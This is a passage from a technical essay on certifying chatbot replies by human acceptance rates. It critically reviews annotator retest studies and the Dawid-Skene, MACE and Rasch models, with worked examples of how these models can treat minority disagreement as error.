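Abercrombie and colleagues then ran a retest of their own. They recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 16 of them completed both rounds, two weeks apart. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything. Each task had 50 items:

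| Task | Same person agrees with own earlier label | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Inference between sentences | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Reference of expressions | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more often than with other raters' labels. This inconsistency is hard to blame on a few careless people, because even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%.

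For offensive language, where there were only two labels, a contradiction rate of 25.6% implies an error rate of about 15%. A certifier should not use that figure, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier raters disagreed, and such items are probably harder to judge consistently. Applied to the reply that 86% of people accepted, an error rate of 15% would give a true acceptance rate of 101%, which is impossible.

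The study also tested whether raters' consistency with themselves helps tell error from disagreement. The idea is that if raters disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are poor. Two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relation to how much raters agreed with each other or with themselves. The idea may be wrong, but the test was weak because the two researchers agreed little on the classifications, and barely more than chance on the reference task.

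In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), raters scored how subjective texts were from 0 to 100, and two of them scored 250 texts again after four months. Each rater's second scores correlated more strongly with the other's second scores (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 for one rater and 0.42 for the other). Both recognised some of the texts but did not remember the scores they had given.

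Selection is probably part of the explanation. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one rater's score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. This favoured texts on which a rater had slipped in the first round, and people seldom make the same slip twice. Context may also have contributed. One rater felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next text lower. A certifier can guard against both problems by retesting a random sample of outputs, including those everyone agreed on, and by shuffling the order.

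### Asking people to judge their own reasons

A repeated verdict cannot show that a rater misunderstood the question, but a written reason sometimes can. For example, a rater who rejects the chatbot's reply and writes "good advice, but he is too young to be left" may have answered the wrong question.

For the VariErr dataset, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label sentence pairs, explain their labels and later judge the explanations. The task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither. The researchers drew their 500 pairs from a collection in which earlier raters had disagreed about every pair. The annotators were the study's first author and master's students in computational linguistics. They could give a pair several labels, with a separate explanation for each. The first round produced 1,933 explanations and the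 second produced 7,732 judgements of them, including 158 answers of "I don't know".

To count errors, the researchers merged identical labels on the same pair, which left 878 distinct labels. They counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still endorsed their own reason, which was true of 129 labels (14.7%). This rule treats "I don't know" as a failure to endorse, so a few of the 129 may reflect doubt more than error.

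Much of the disagreement remained. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so many pairs still had more than one label that somebody stood by. Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The figure of 14.7% depends heavily on who decides what an error is. The researchers also tried letting colleagues decide, keeping a reason if at least two of the other three annotators endorsed it. By that standard, 236 of the 878 labels fail, or 27%. Colleagues' endorsements are also a poor guide to what a person will retract. Of the 100 labels with the fewest endorsements, the original annotators judged 47 to be errors and stood by the other 53. A certifier who let a panel overrule dissenters would therefore throw out many verdicts that the dissenters still hold.

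Error rates also differed widely between labels. The annotators withdrew a quarter of the "contradiction" labels and a fifth of the "entailment" labels, but only 6% of the "neutral" ones. An acceptance study should not assume without evidence that false rejections and false acceptances are equally common.

The 14.7% figure does not apply to acceptance studies. The sentence pairs were unusually contentious, the annotators were trained, and the figure describes merged labels rather than the chance that a person errs in a single verdict. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried the procedure only on natural language inference in English. Chew and colleagues later fitted their measurement model to the same data.

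The design is more promising, with some changes. In language inference, annotators can often see from the text that a reason fails. The dissenter who thinks ten is too young has nothing comparable to check, so she will probably endorse her reason whenever she sees it. That is the right result if her objection is sincere, but people may also defend a careless reason because they recognise it as their own. The certifier should show each rater only their own reason, since other people's reasons might persuade them. Raters who accept an output should also have to explain and reconsider their judgment. If only objectors do, the procedure will remove false rejections but not false acceptances, which inflates the certified figure.

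### Correcting a whole dataset

An older method used the retest formula directly, without considering raters' reasons. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used it in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to estimate how many people would agree with the decisions of programs that detect toxic comments. Developers usually tested such programs against the majority label, so a program could get a perfect score while a large minority disagreed with it.

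Gordon and colleagues compared the programs with each rater's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they could judge the same comment attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how often a rater's label differs from their primary label, using the retest formula.
2. Use that rate to correct the split of labels on each comment.
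3. Draw a new set of labels, at least ten per comment, from the corrected split.
4. Score the program against the new labels.

Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, had 1.8 million comments with four to ten raters each, and 100,696 cases in which someone had rated the same comment again. Hardly anyone had rated a comment more than twice, so the researchers pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement and estimated one rate for each pool. For a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic, 29.1% of retests in its pool contradicted the first label, which implies an error rate of 17.6%. With two possible labels, the correction is the misclassification formula with equal error rates. It turns the 60–40 split into about 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

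The same was true of the dataset as a whole, where the average error rate was 12.2%. Gordon and colleagues measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a program ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. A hypothetical program that always matched the majority would score 1.0 against majority labels, but only 0.70 against all the raw labels and 0.73 after those labels were corrected for error. Error as they measured it therefore explained only a small part of the drop, and stable differences between people explained most of it. The best published program had scored 0.95 against majority labels, higher than any program could score against the corrected ones.

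The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, and took the most frequent label as the primary one. The observed error rate was 10.1%, close to the estimated 11.2%. But the correction closed only 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on primary labels.

For certification, the method has two serious drawbacks. First, the correction removes any minority smaller than the estimated error rate. If 10% of raters reject a reply and the error rate for its pool is 12%, the corrected result is unanimous acceptance. Second, a primary label may not reflect a settled judgement. Someone who would accept a reply 55 times out of 100 has "accept" as her primary label, even if she has never made up her mind. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a fact checker who contradicts himself has probably not made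 a mistake, and may have attended to different parts of the article each time.

For datasets without retests, they proposed predicting each rater's labels from those of similar raters and counting each wrong prediction as a rater error. This can overcount errors, because a rater can be consistent but hard to predict. On a collection of web pages rated for adult content, retests gave an error rate of 5.4%, while the prediction method gave 22.6%.

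### Consistency without a second asking

The same difficulty affects a newer method that uses a language model. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) gave a model ten comments with one rater's labels and asked it to predict the rater's other labels. If the model predicted poorly, they classed the rater as inconsistent and removed all of that rater's labels. The method needs no retest and does not compare raters with the majority, so in principle it keeps the labels of people whose views are unusual but coherent.

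Dutta and colleagues tried the method on two collections of comments rated for offensiveness. At the threshold they favoured, it kept about 70% of the raters in one collection and 55% in the other. Some removals look justified. One rater marked a friendly remark about former students as offensive and a comment containing a racial slur as acceptable. Another case is less clear, because the rater gave different marks to two comments that both opposed government control of abortion. The first comment also disapproved of abortion and called the rioting over it ridiculous, while the second attacked the religious right. Someone with firm political views could find the first offensive and the second fair.

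After the removals, a language model predicted the majority opinion of Democrats, Republicans and independents more accurately. It was also more accurate than after removals by CrowdTruth, an older method that scores raters by their agreement with others. This is weak evidence that the removed raters were careless, because discarding people whose labels a language model predicts poorly should make the remaining labels easier to predict. Dutta and colleagues did not compare their scores with real retests, and they concede that their method has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from inconsistency.

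Removing 30% to 45% of raters on this basis would be reckless in an acceptance study, since people with complicated standards might be removed first. It would also keep anyone who accepts everything, because such a rater is very easy to predict. A certifier could still use the scores to decide whom to retest first, as long as a random sample of the other raters is retested too.

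## What happens to disagreement in the Dawid-Skene model?

A retest requires a second verdict from the same people, while the usual alternative requires only one verdict per person on each output, provided several people judge many of the same outputs. A program then uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each rater errs. Most such programs derive from a model that Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

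Dawid and Skene studied errors in patients' medical records. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalyse the original data. Five anaesthetists read a standard form on each of 45 patients awaiting surgery and graded the patient's health from 1 to 4. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart. Nobody knew the right grades, but the model estimated the probability of each grade for each patient and a set of error rates for each anaesthetist. For most patients in the reanalysis, one grade had a probability close to 100%. Patient 3 was an exception, with a 39% probability of grade 1 and a 61% probability of grade 2.

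### One correct label per output

The model assumes that every output has a single correct label, which nobody observes. For verdicts on a chatbot's replies, the label is "accept" or "reject". Let π be the share of outputs whose correct label is "accept". It differs from an acceptance rate, which is a share of people.

Each rater has a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each verdict for each correct label. With two labels, two numbers are enough to fill it:

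| Correct label | Rater j accepts | Rater j rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | s(j) | 1 − s(j) |
| Reject | 1 − t(j) | t(j) |

A harsh rater has a low s and a high t, and a lenient rater has the reverse. The model can therefore represent severity as well as carelessness, though it treats both as error.

Finally, the model assumes that, for a given correct label, one rater's error does not make another's more likely. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality.

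Under these assumptions, "error" now means a departure from the output's correct label, rather than from the rater's own settled judgement. If two people hold different settled judgements about the same reply, at least one of them must be wrong, so the model cannot represent genuine disagreement.

### The two alternating steps

Dawid and Skene knew neither the correct labels nor the raters' error rates, so they estimated both using a general method called expectation-maximisation, or EM. They alternated between estimating each rater's error rates from the current estimates of the correct labels and using those error rates to work out which labels were probably correct.

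The first step takes the current error rates as given and estimates the labels. For output i, let A(i) be the probability of the recorded verdicts if the correct label is "accept", and R(i) their probability if it is "reject". Because errors are independent, each is a product with one factor per rater:

- A(i) multiplies s(j) for every rater who accepted and 1 − s(j) for every rater who rejected.
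- R(i) multiplies 1 − t(j) for every rater who accepted and t(j) for every rater who rejected.

The probability that "accept" is the correct label is then

w(i) = πA(i) / (πA(i) + (1 − π)R(i)).

The second step takes these probabilities as given and re-estimates the error rates, counting each output as partly acceptable and partly not:

s(j) = (sum of w(i) over the outputs that j accepted) / (sum of w(i) over all outputs that j judged)

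t(j) = (sum of 1 − w(i) over the outputs that j rejected) / (sum of 1 − w(i) over all outputs that j judged)

The new π is the average of w(i). The program repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Different programs start from different values. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) draws each rater's accuracy at random between 50% and 100% and treats both labels as equally likely throughout. Others start from the majority vote. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

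### Error rates without an answer key

It may seem impossible to measure mistakes without knowing the right answers. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, show how it works in the simplest case, where each rater has a single error rate, e, for both labels. Raters 1 and 2 agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

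q₁₂ = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂).

Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown error rates. If everyone is right more often than wrong, the solution for rater 1 is

e₁ = ½ − √[(q₁₂ − ½)(q₁₃ − ½) / (2(q₂₃ − ½))].

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The formula gives error rates of 10% for rater 1, 20% for rater 2 and 30% for rater 3. Rater 1 agrees most with the other two, so if the correct label is the only thing the three have in common, rater 1 must match it most often.

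With two error rates per rater, agreement between pairs of raters is no longer enough to estimate them, so *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) uses statistics on three raters at a time. Three raters can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an output. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: π, three values of s and three of t. Asking one person three times gave a similar match between equations and unknowns, but π is the share of outputs that are acceptable, not the share of people who accept one output.

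Joglekar and colleagues tested their formula on three datasets. They drew random trios of workers, computed a confidence interval for each worker's error rate, and checked how often the measured rate fell inside it. At every confidence level above 70%, this happened about as often as intended, or more often. The result was encouraging because the workers tended to make mistakes on the same hard tasks, which broke the formula's assumptions.

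In one of the three datasets, though, the researchers had no answer key and treated the majority's answer as correct. Workers judged, among other things, whether an image showed the sky and whether it was beautiful. Comparing workers' answers with the majority's is a reasonable way to find errors about the sky, but it could not distinguish a careless worker from one with unusual taste when the question was about beauty.

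### Eight acceptances out of ten

Suppose ten people judge the reply about the ten-year-old, and eight accept it. Take all ten to be 80% accurate on both labels, and treat the two labels as equally likely beforehand. An acceptance is then four times as probable if the correct label is "accept" (0.8 against 0.2), and a rejection is four times as probable if it is "reject". The eight acceptances multiply the odds by 4 eight times, and the two rejections divide them by 4 twice:

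odds = 4⁸ / 4² = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1.

The probability that "accept" is the correct label is therefore 99.98%. This result no longer shows that only 80% of raters accepted the reply. The model attributes the two rejections out of ten to rater error, because that is how many we would expect for an acceptable reply if raters err 20% of the time.

With equally accurate raters, only the margin between acceptances and rejections affects the odds. If 100 people judged the reply and 53 accepted it while 47 rejected it, the margin would again be six and the odds again 4,096 to 1.

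A certifier who read 99.98% as an acceptance rate would be badly misled. If the ten people were a random sample and made no errors, the certifier could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 49% of the population accepts the reply.

### A minority scored as incompetent

The example took the raters' accuracy as given. When the program estimates their accuracy instead, people with unusual values also lose influence. Suppose ten people judge 1,000 replies without making any mistakes. All ten accept 750 replies and reject 50 terrible ones. The other 200 concern leaving children unsupervised. Eight people accept all 200, and two reject them all because they have stricter views about children's safety.

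The model fits these data best if "accept" is the correct label for 950 replies. The eight then appear to have made no errors, while the other two appear to have wrongly rejected 200 of 950 acceptable replies, an error rate of 21% when the true rate is zero. The 10% acceptance quantile is 0.8, but a certifier who used the model's probabilities as acceptance rates would report 1.0.

The two steps can reinforce each other. In the ten-person example, suppose the program lowers its estimate of the two dissenters' accuracy from 80% to 60%. Each of their rejections then divides the odds in favour of "accept" by 1.5 instead of 4, and those odds rise from 4,096 to 1 to about 29,000 to 1. In simulations reported in *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found that the model recovered the majority's labels but missed more of the minority's as the groups disagreed about more items.

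Shared values break the independence assumption, and the certifier can often see this in the data. If two people each rejected 21% of the 950 replies by independent mistakes, they would both reject the same reply about 42 times, and only one of them would reject a reply about 316 times. In the example, they reject together 200 times and never alone. Independent mistakes cannot produce this pattern, but a shared misreading of the question could, so the certifier would still have to ask the two people for their reasons.

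The model's inferred label can differ from the majority's. Without the 50 terrible replies, the best fit would put the 200 disputed replies in the "reject" class. The two objectors would then have perfect records, and the other eight would appear to accept everything. A program that started from the majority vote would begin by labelling every reply acceptable and might never reach this solution. The hidden label is whichever two-way division of the replies best explains the agreement among raters, and it may not match anyone's idea of correctness.

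Medical statisticians meet this problem when they apply the same kind of model to diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that tests often measure the same biomarker and so tend to err together. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased estimates of accuracy, with intervals that missed the true value too often. Either fault would undermine a certificate with a stated confidence level. Even so, these models did much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible.

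### Questions with one answer

In the model's defence, that last result is reasonable when raters are checking a fact. Suppose a company requires every reply about a painkiller to state the maximum daily dose, and raters check whether it does. If eight say yes and two say no, the two have almost certainly overlooked a sentence. The company needs to know whether the dose is there, not what share of the public thinks it is, so odds of 4,096 to 1 are a sensible answer.

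For such questions, the model can also improve on a majority vote because it gives accurate raters more weight. If two people who are right 95% of the time disagree with five who are right 60% of the time, the model favors the pair's answer by odds of about 48 to 1.

The model's original application was closer to this case than to questions of taste, as is another common use, detecting tooth decay from dentists' readings of X-rays. An AI company could reasonably use the model to certify that its chatbot follows written rules, as long as the rules are clear. If a rule required an "adequate" warning, raters would again apply their own standards, and the model would count ratings based on the less common standard as errors.

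### MACE and careless raters

The best-known variant is MACE, a program from *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013). MACE is meant to catch "spammers", paid raters who answer quickly without regard to the right label. In the model, rater j copies the correct label with probability θ(j), and otherwise ignores the output and answers from a fixed habit, such as always pressing the first button or choosing at random.

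If ξ(j) is the chance that this habit produces an acceptance, then

s(j) = θ(j) + (1 − θ(j))ξ(j) and 1 − t(j) = (1 − θ(j))ξ(j).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives θ(j) = s(j) + t(j) − 1. With two labels, MACE can therefore describe the same raters as the Dawid-Skene model, except those who do worse than chance. The main differences are that MACE assumes beforehand that the labels are equally likely and, in one version, that raters probably either try hard or don't try at all.

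Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. On all three, its estimates of the raters' trustworthiness correlated at about 0.9 with their actual accuracy, while the correlations for a standard measure of agreement between raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. MACE's labels were only slightly more accurate than those from majority voting, rising from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and staying at 99% on the third.

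"Learning Whom to Trust with MACE" acknowledges that its central assumption, that people who try always give the correct label, is unrealistic. The assumption is also unfair when people are judging whether they accept a reply, because MACE would treat each of the two strict raters in the earlier example as someone who doesn't read 21% of the replies and presses "reject" on all of those.

MACE would still treat the strict raters better than a simple agreement score would. In the same example, a person who accepted every reply without reading it would match the inferred labels on 95% of replies, while the strict raters match them on 80%. MACE would give that person a trustworthiness of zero and the strict raters 0.79, because that person accepts even the terrible replies. This result depends on having enough terrible replies in the sample.

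Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for datasets that still contained known spammers and found only two. In one, 123 people had rated 350 items for safety, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of crowdworkers about their experience of the work, and 40 of its 207 respondents were spammers. The researchers ranked the raters with MACE and two other methods and removed those with the lowest scores.

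On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety ratings, MACE did better than removing nobody only while it removed fewer than 10% of raters. With every method, removing more than about 5% eventually moved the average rating away from that of the genuine raters. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that these methods often remove people who disagree and leave the spammers in. In an acceptance study, both mistakes would raise the certified figure.

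### Difficult items

The original model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every output with the same correct label. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, relax this. In their fullest model, the chance that rater j gives the correct label to item i is

λ(i) + (1 − λ(i)) / (1 + exp(−δ(i)(α(j) − β(i)))).

Here α(j) is the rater's ability, which may differ between the two labels, and β(i) is the item's difficulty. δ(i) is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates able raters from poor ones, and λ(i) is the chance of labelling the item correctly by guessing. If every item has zero difficulty, a discrimination of one and no guessing, the formula reduces to the Dawid-Skene model.

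Han and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to two datasets. In one, five dentists had judged about 4,000 X-rays, and in the other, nearly 200 online workers had judged whether one sentence implied another. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial votes and compared the number of positive votes per item with the number in the real data. The Dawid-Skene model produced too many evenly split items in both datasets. Versions that included item difficulty, with or without discrimination, came much closer, but adding guessing produced too few split votes on the sentence task.

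Variation in item difficulty changes how often raters are unanimous, even when their average accuracy stays the same. If ten raters are each right 80% of the time on every item, they will all be right on about 11% of items. If instead half the items are easy and half are hard, and each rater is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 61% on the hard ones, average accuracy is still 80%, but they will all be right on about 46% of items.

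The misfit is a useful warning to certifiers that verdicts vary between outputs more than the model allows. But genuine disagreement would also produce it, because some outputs are acceptable to almost everyone while others divide people by their values. If 40% of people sincerely object to an output, the extended model can label it "accept" with high difficulty and count their objections as mistakes on a hard question. The extended model's better fit to the votes is therefore not evidence that the dissenters erred.

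The extension also excludes raters who are wrong more often than right, which rules out a mirror-image solution like the one in the retest model. This is sensible for X-rays, but in an acceptance study, someone whose values mostly oppose the majority's would look like a rater who answers at random. It is also unclear whether the data can always determine so many quantities. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody had settled this question for earlier models with item difficulty.

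### STABLEVAL's "expected credit"

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid-Skene model directly to the evaluation of AI systems. They argue that disagreement is a signal that evaluators should model, and they want system rankings that do not change when different people do the rating. They claim in their plain-language summary that the method distinguishes genuinely ambiguous items from those where judges make mistakes.

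The method estimates confusion matrices and label probabilities by the two steps described above, with some smoothing. It then computes an "expected credit" for each output, the average of the label values weighted by their probabilities. If the three labels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, an output with a 10% chance of being partly correct and a 90% chance of being correct gets a credit of 0.95. A system's score is the average credit of its outputs. Ordinary Dawid-Skene scoring rounds each output to its most likely label, whereas Bonagiri and colleagues keep the probabilities.

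Expected credit therefore estimates correctness. For accept or reject verdicts, it equals w(i), the probability that "accept" is the correct label, so the reply that eight out of ten people accepted gets a credit of 0.9998. Suppose 60% of people accept a reply and the raters are modeled as 80% accurate. A panel of ten that splits 6 to 4 gives a credit of 0.94, and a panel of 100 that splits 60 to 40 gives a credit of almost 1, whereas an estimate of the acceptance rate would approach 0.6 as the panel grew.

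The same thing happened in the paper's data. On MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, the raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses, and pairs of raters agreed 53% of the time. Yet the Dawid-Skene model's most probable label had an average probability of 93.5%, and only 8% of responses counted as highly ambiguous.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested stability by repeatedly dropping some of the raters and measuring how much the systems' ranks moved, with mixed results. On MT-Bench, the typical movement was 0.26 places with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid-Skene and 0.20 with expected credit. On two datasets with only two systems each, no method's ranking changed. On a small medical dataset with two raters, expected credit was the least stable, at 0.59 places against 0.50 for the other methods.

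They also simulated raters judging outputs whose correctness was known. Dawid-Skene had the lowest error in every setting. Expected credit did not consistently beat majority voting in these results, although the paper states that it did. With three labels per output, for example, its mean squared error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority voting. Expected credit had a clear advantage when many raters were adversarial. Because each simulated output had a correct label, none of these tests could show whether the method recovers an acceptance rate.

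A certificate also depends on a system's absolute score, which is less reliable here than the ranking. To use MT-Bench, the researchers had to convert wins, ties and losses into degrees of correctness. GPT-4 scored 0.75 when ties counted as losses and 0.93 when they counted as wins, although the order of the six systems hardly changed. With a threshold of 0.9, GPT-4 would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

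A stable ranking also doesn't show that the method has given dissenters proper weight, since a method that consistently discounted them could be stable too. Bonagiri and colleagues themselves warn that models of this kind, if misapplied, could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

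## Can item response theory tell a harsh rater from stricter values?

Item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for scoring exams, can do without the Dawid-Skene model's assumption of one correct label per output. Applied to acceptance, it gives each rater a leniency and each output an objectionability, and the chance of an acceptance depends on the gap between them:

log( P(i,j) / (1 − P(i,j)) ) = b(j) − d(i).

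Here P(i,j) is the probability that rater j accepts output i, b(j) is the rater's leniency and d(i) is the output's objectionability. In an exam, b would be a student's ability and d the difficulty of a question. The left-hand side is the log-odds of acceptance, measured in logits. The chance of acceptance is 50% if leniency equals objectionability, 73% if leniency is 1 logit higher, and 88% if it is 2 logits higher. The version of Dawid-Skene with item difficulty uses a similar formula to predict whether a rater gives the correct label, whereas this one predicts only whether she accepts.

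This simplest version is called the Rasch model. Other versions multiply the gap by a number called the discrimination, which can vary by output or by rater. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, give each rater a discrimination that measures how closely her verdicts follow the scale. Suppose a rater has a leniency of 2. If her discrimination is 3, she accepts an output that scores 0 on objectionability 99.8% of the time and one that scores 4 0.2% of the time. If her discrimination is 0.2, she accepts the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, which is close to choosing at random.

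Low discrimination can therefore be a sign of carelessness. But a rater who judges by a different standard from the rest of the panel will also have low discrimination, because her verdicts don't follow the panel's scale. A careless rater who accepts everything can look like an attentive but very lenient one.

When raters answer several questions on a graded scale, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

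log( P(n,i,j,k) / P(n,i,j,k−1) ) = θ(n) − δ(i) − ρ(j) − τ(j,k).

The left-hand side is the log-odds that rater j gives output n a score of k rather than k − 1 on question i. θ(n) is the quality of the output, δ(i) is how hard it is to score well on the question, ρ(j) is the rater's severity, and τ(j,k) is the rater's threshold between the two scores. With one question and only "accept" and "reject" to choose from, this reduces to the first formula, where leniency is severity with the sign reversed.

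### What makes severity measurable

Suppose two people judge the same few hundred replies and disagree about 50 of them. The first accepts 44 of the 50, and the second accepts the other six. In the Rasch model, if b is a person's leniency, the odds that the first person accepted any reply they disagree about are exp(b(1) − b(2)), because the reply's objectionability cancels out. The observed odds are 44 to 6, or about 7.3, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so the first person is about 2 logits more lenient. The certifier can estimate this without knowing how good any of the replies were.

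This works only if raters disagree in both directions. *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data*, from the makers of the Rasch program Winsteps, explains that two people are connected if each succeeds on an item that the other fails. If the first person had accepted all 50 disputed replies, the estimated gap would be infinite. The same would happen with the ten error-free raters in the Dawid-Skene example, because the two strict ones never accepted anything that the other eight rejected. A finite gap requires some verdicts that go against the general order, whether through slips or individual taste.

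People who never judge the same output can still be compared if a chain of other judges connects them. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) illustrates this with 32 students who each wrote three essays. If all 12 judges mark every essay, there are 1,152 ratings. A reduced plan needs 180, and a minimal plan with one judge per essay needs 96. The minimal plan works because different judges mark essays by the same student, though the estimates are much less precise. Chatbot replies have no such link unless several people judge each reply or the certifier assumes that groups of replies are equally good.

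If no shared raters or replies link two panels, even indirectly, the estimates are ambiguous. Suppose one panel accepts 60% of the replies about parenting and a separate panel accepts 90% of the replies about cooking. The parenting panel may be harsh, or the parenting replies may be worse. Linacre notes that all the values in one disconnected group can move up or down together without changing the model's fit. The analyst then has to assume either that the two sets of replies are equally hard to accept or that the two panels are alike on average. Randomly assigning raters to panels would justify the second assumption.

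Even when every rater judges every output, the model's predictions depend only on the difference between a rater's leniency and an output's objectionability. Adding 1 to every leniency and every objectionability leaves the predictions unchanged, so analysts fix the zero point by convention. The verdicts can therefore show that one rater is stricter than another, but not how strict a rater should be.

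Precise estimates also take a lot of data. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* recommends 30 observations for each rater and each output. Even then, if a rater accepts 80% of 30 similar replies, the estimate of her severity is uncertain by about 0.9 logits in either direction. The 59-person test cannot estimate individual severity because each person judges only one reply.

### Three acceptance rates from one set of verdicts

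Suppose half the population has a leniency of 2 and the other half has a leniency of 0. The reply about the ten-year-old has an objectionability of 0, so the lenient half accept it with a probability of 0.88 and the strict half with a probability of 0.50. The acceptance rate depends on how the certifier interprets the difference:

| Treatment of the strict half | Leniency used | Acceptance rate |
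|---|---|---|
| Their standards are real | 2 and 0 | 0.69 |
| Severity is adjusted to the average | 1 for everyone | 0.73 |
| They are mistaken | 2 for everyone | 0.88 |

If the certificate requires an acceptance rate of 0.70, the reply fails under the first treatment and passes under the other two.

If the strict half hold stricter values, the correct figure is 0.69. The figure of 0.73 describes a person with a leniency of 1, which nobody in this population has. It is higher than 0.69 because the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens near 100%, so the lenient half's extra leniency raises acceptance less than the strict half's severity lowers it.

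The adjusted figure becomes more misleading as the population becomes more divided. If the two halves had leniencies of 4 and −2, the average would still be 1 and the adjusted figure would still be 0.73, but only 55% of verdicts would be acceptances.

The third figure, 0.88, is correct only if the strict half would, after careful thought, accept the reply as readily as everyone else. But 0.69 is so close to the threshold that a few mistakes would matter. If one in 20 strict raters were misusing the buttons in this way, the true rate would reach 0.70.

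Even the figure of 0.69 depends on what a probability of 0.50 means. Half of the strict people may firmly accept the reply while the other half firmly reject it, or each of them may be undecided. The model makes the same predictions for single verdicts in both cases, but retesting the same people could distinguish them.

### One parameter with several names

A harsh scoring habit and a strict moral standard can produce the same value of ρ(j). Researchers choose between these readings when they name the parameter. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used a Rasch model, in which this parameter is normally called "ability", but renamed it "tendency" because the study assumed no correct answers about what counts as hate speech.

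*VetScore* (2026), which tests AI answers to veterinary questions, corrects ratings of potential harm for each annotator's "harm sensitivity" and treats the differences as differences in how annotators use the scale. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, call annotators' strictness a "perspective" but also adjust for it when they score comments. This adjustment is reasonable for placing comments on a common scale, but in a certificate it would remove the differences between people that the certifier is trying to count.

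Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of model but reach the opposite conclusion in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*. They analysed five people's verdicts on the safety of 100 chatbot conversations. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits, which means the harshest rater's odds of choosing the more harmful of two adjacent answers were 12 times the most lenient rater's. They write that such a gap would call for training in an ordinary assessment, but they regard it here as a legitimate difference in how people perceive harm, because the dataset's creators had set out to capture diverse views.

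Niu and colleagues also checked each rater's fit by comparing the scatter in that person's ratings with the scatter the model predicts. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and all five raters fell between 0.89 and 1.16. This is some evidence against random answering, but it does not support one reading of severity over the other, because a person who marks everything down out of habit can be just as predictable as a person with strict principles. Niu and colleagues base their reading on the purpose of the dataset, which is a sensible reason to keep the disagreement but doesn't show that any particular rater meant what she recorded.

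### A correction that changed the ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat a rater's severity as an error to remove. They reanalysed ratings that OpenAI published with its research on training language models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models, from human writers, and from a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. When two raters scored the same summary, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.31 to 0.50.

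The researchers estimated each rater's severity and centrality, the tendency to score near the middle of the scale. Most severities were near zero, but three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. Rater 10, one of the harsh raters, also stood out for scoring near the middle.

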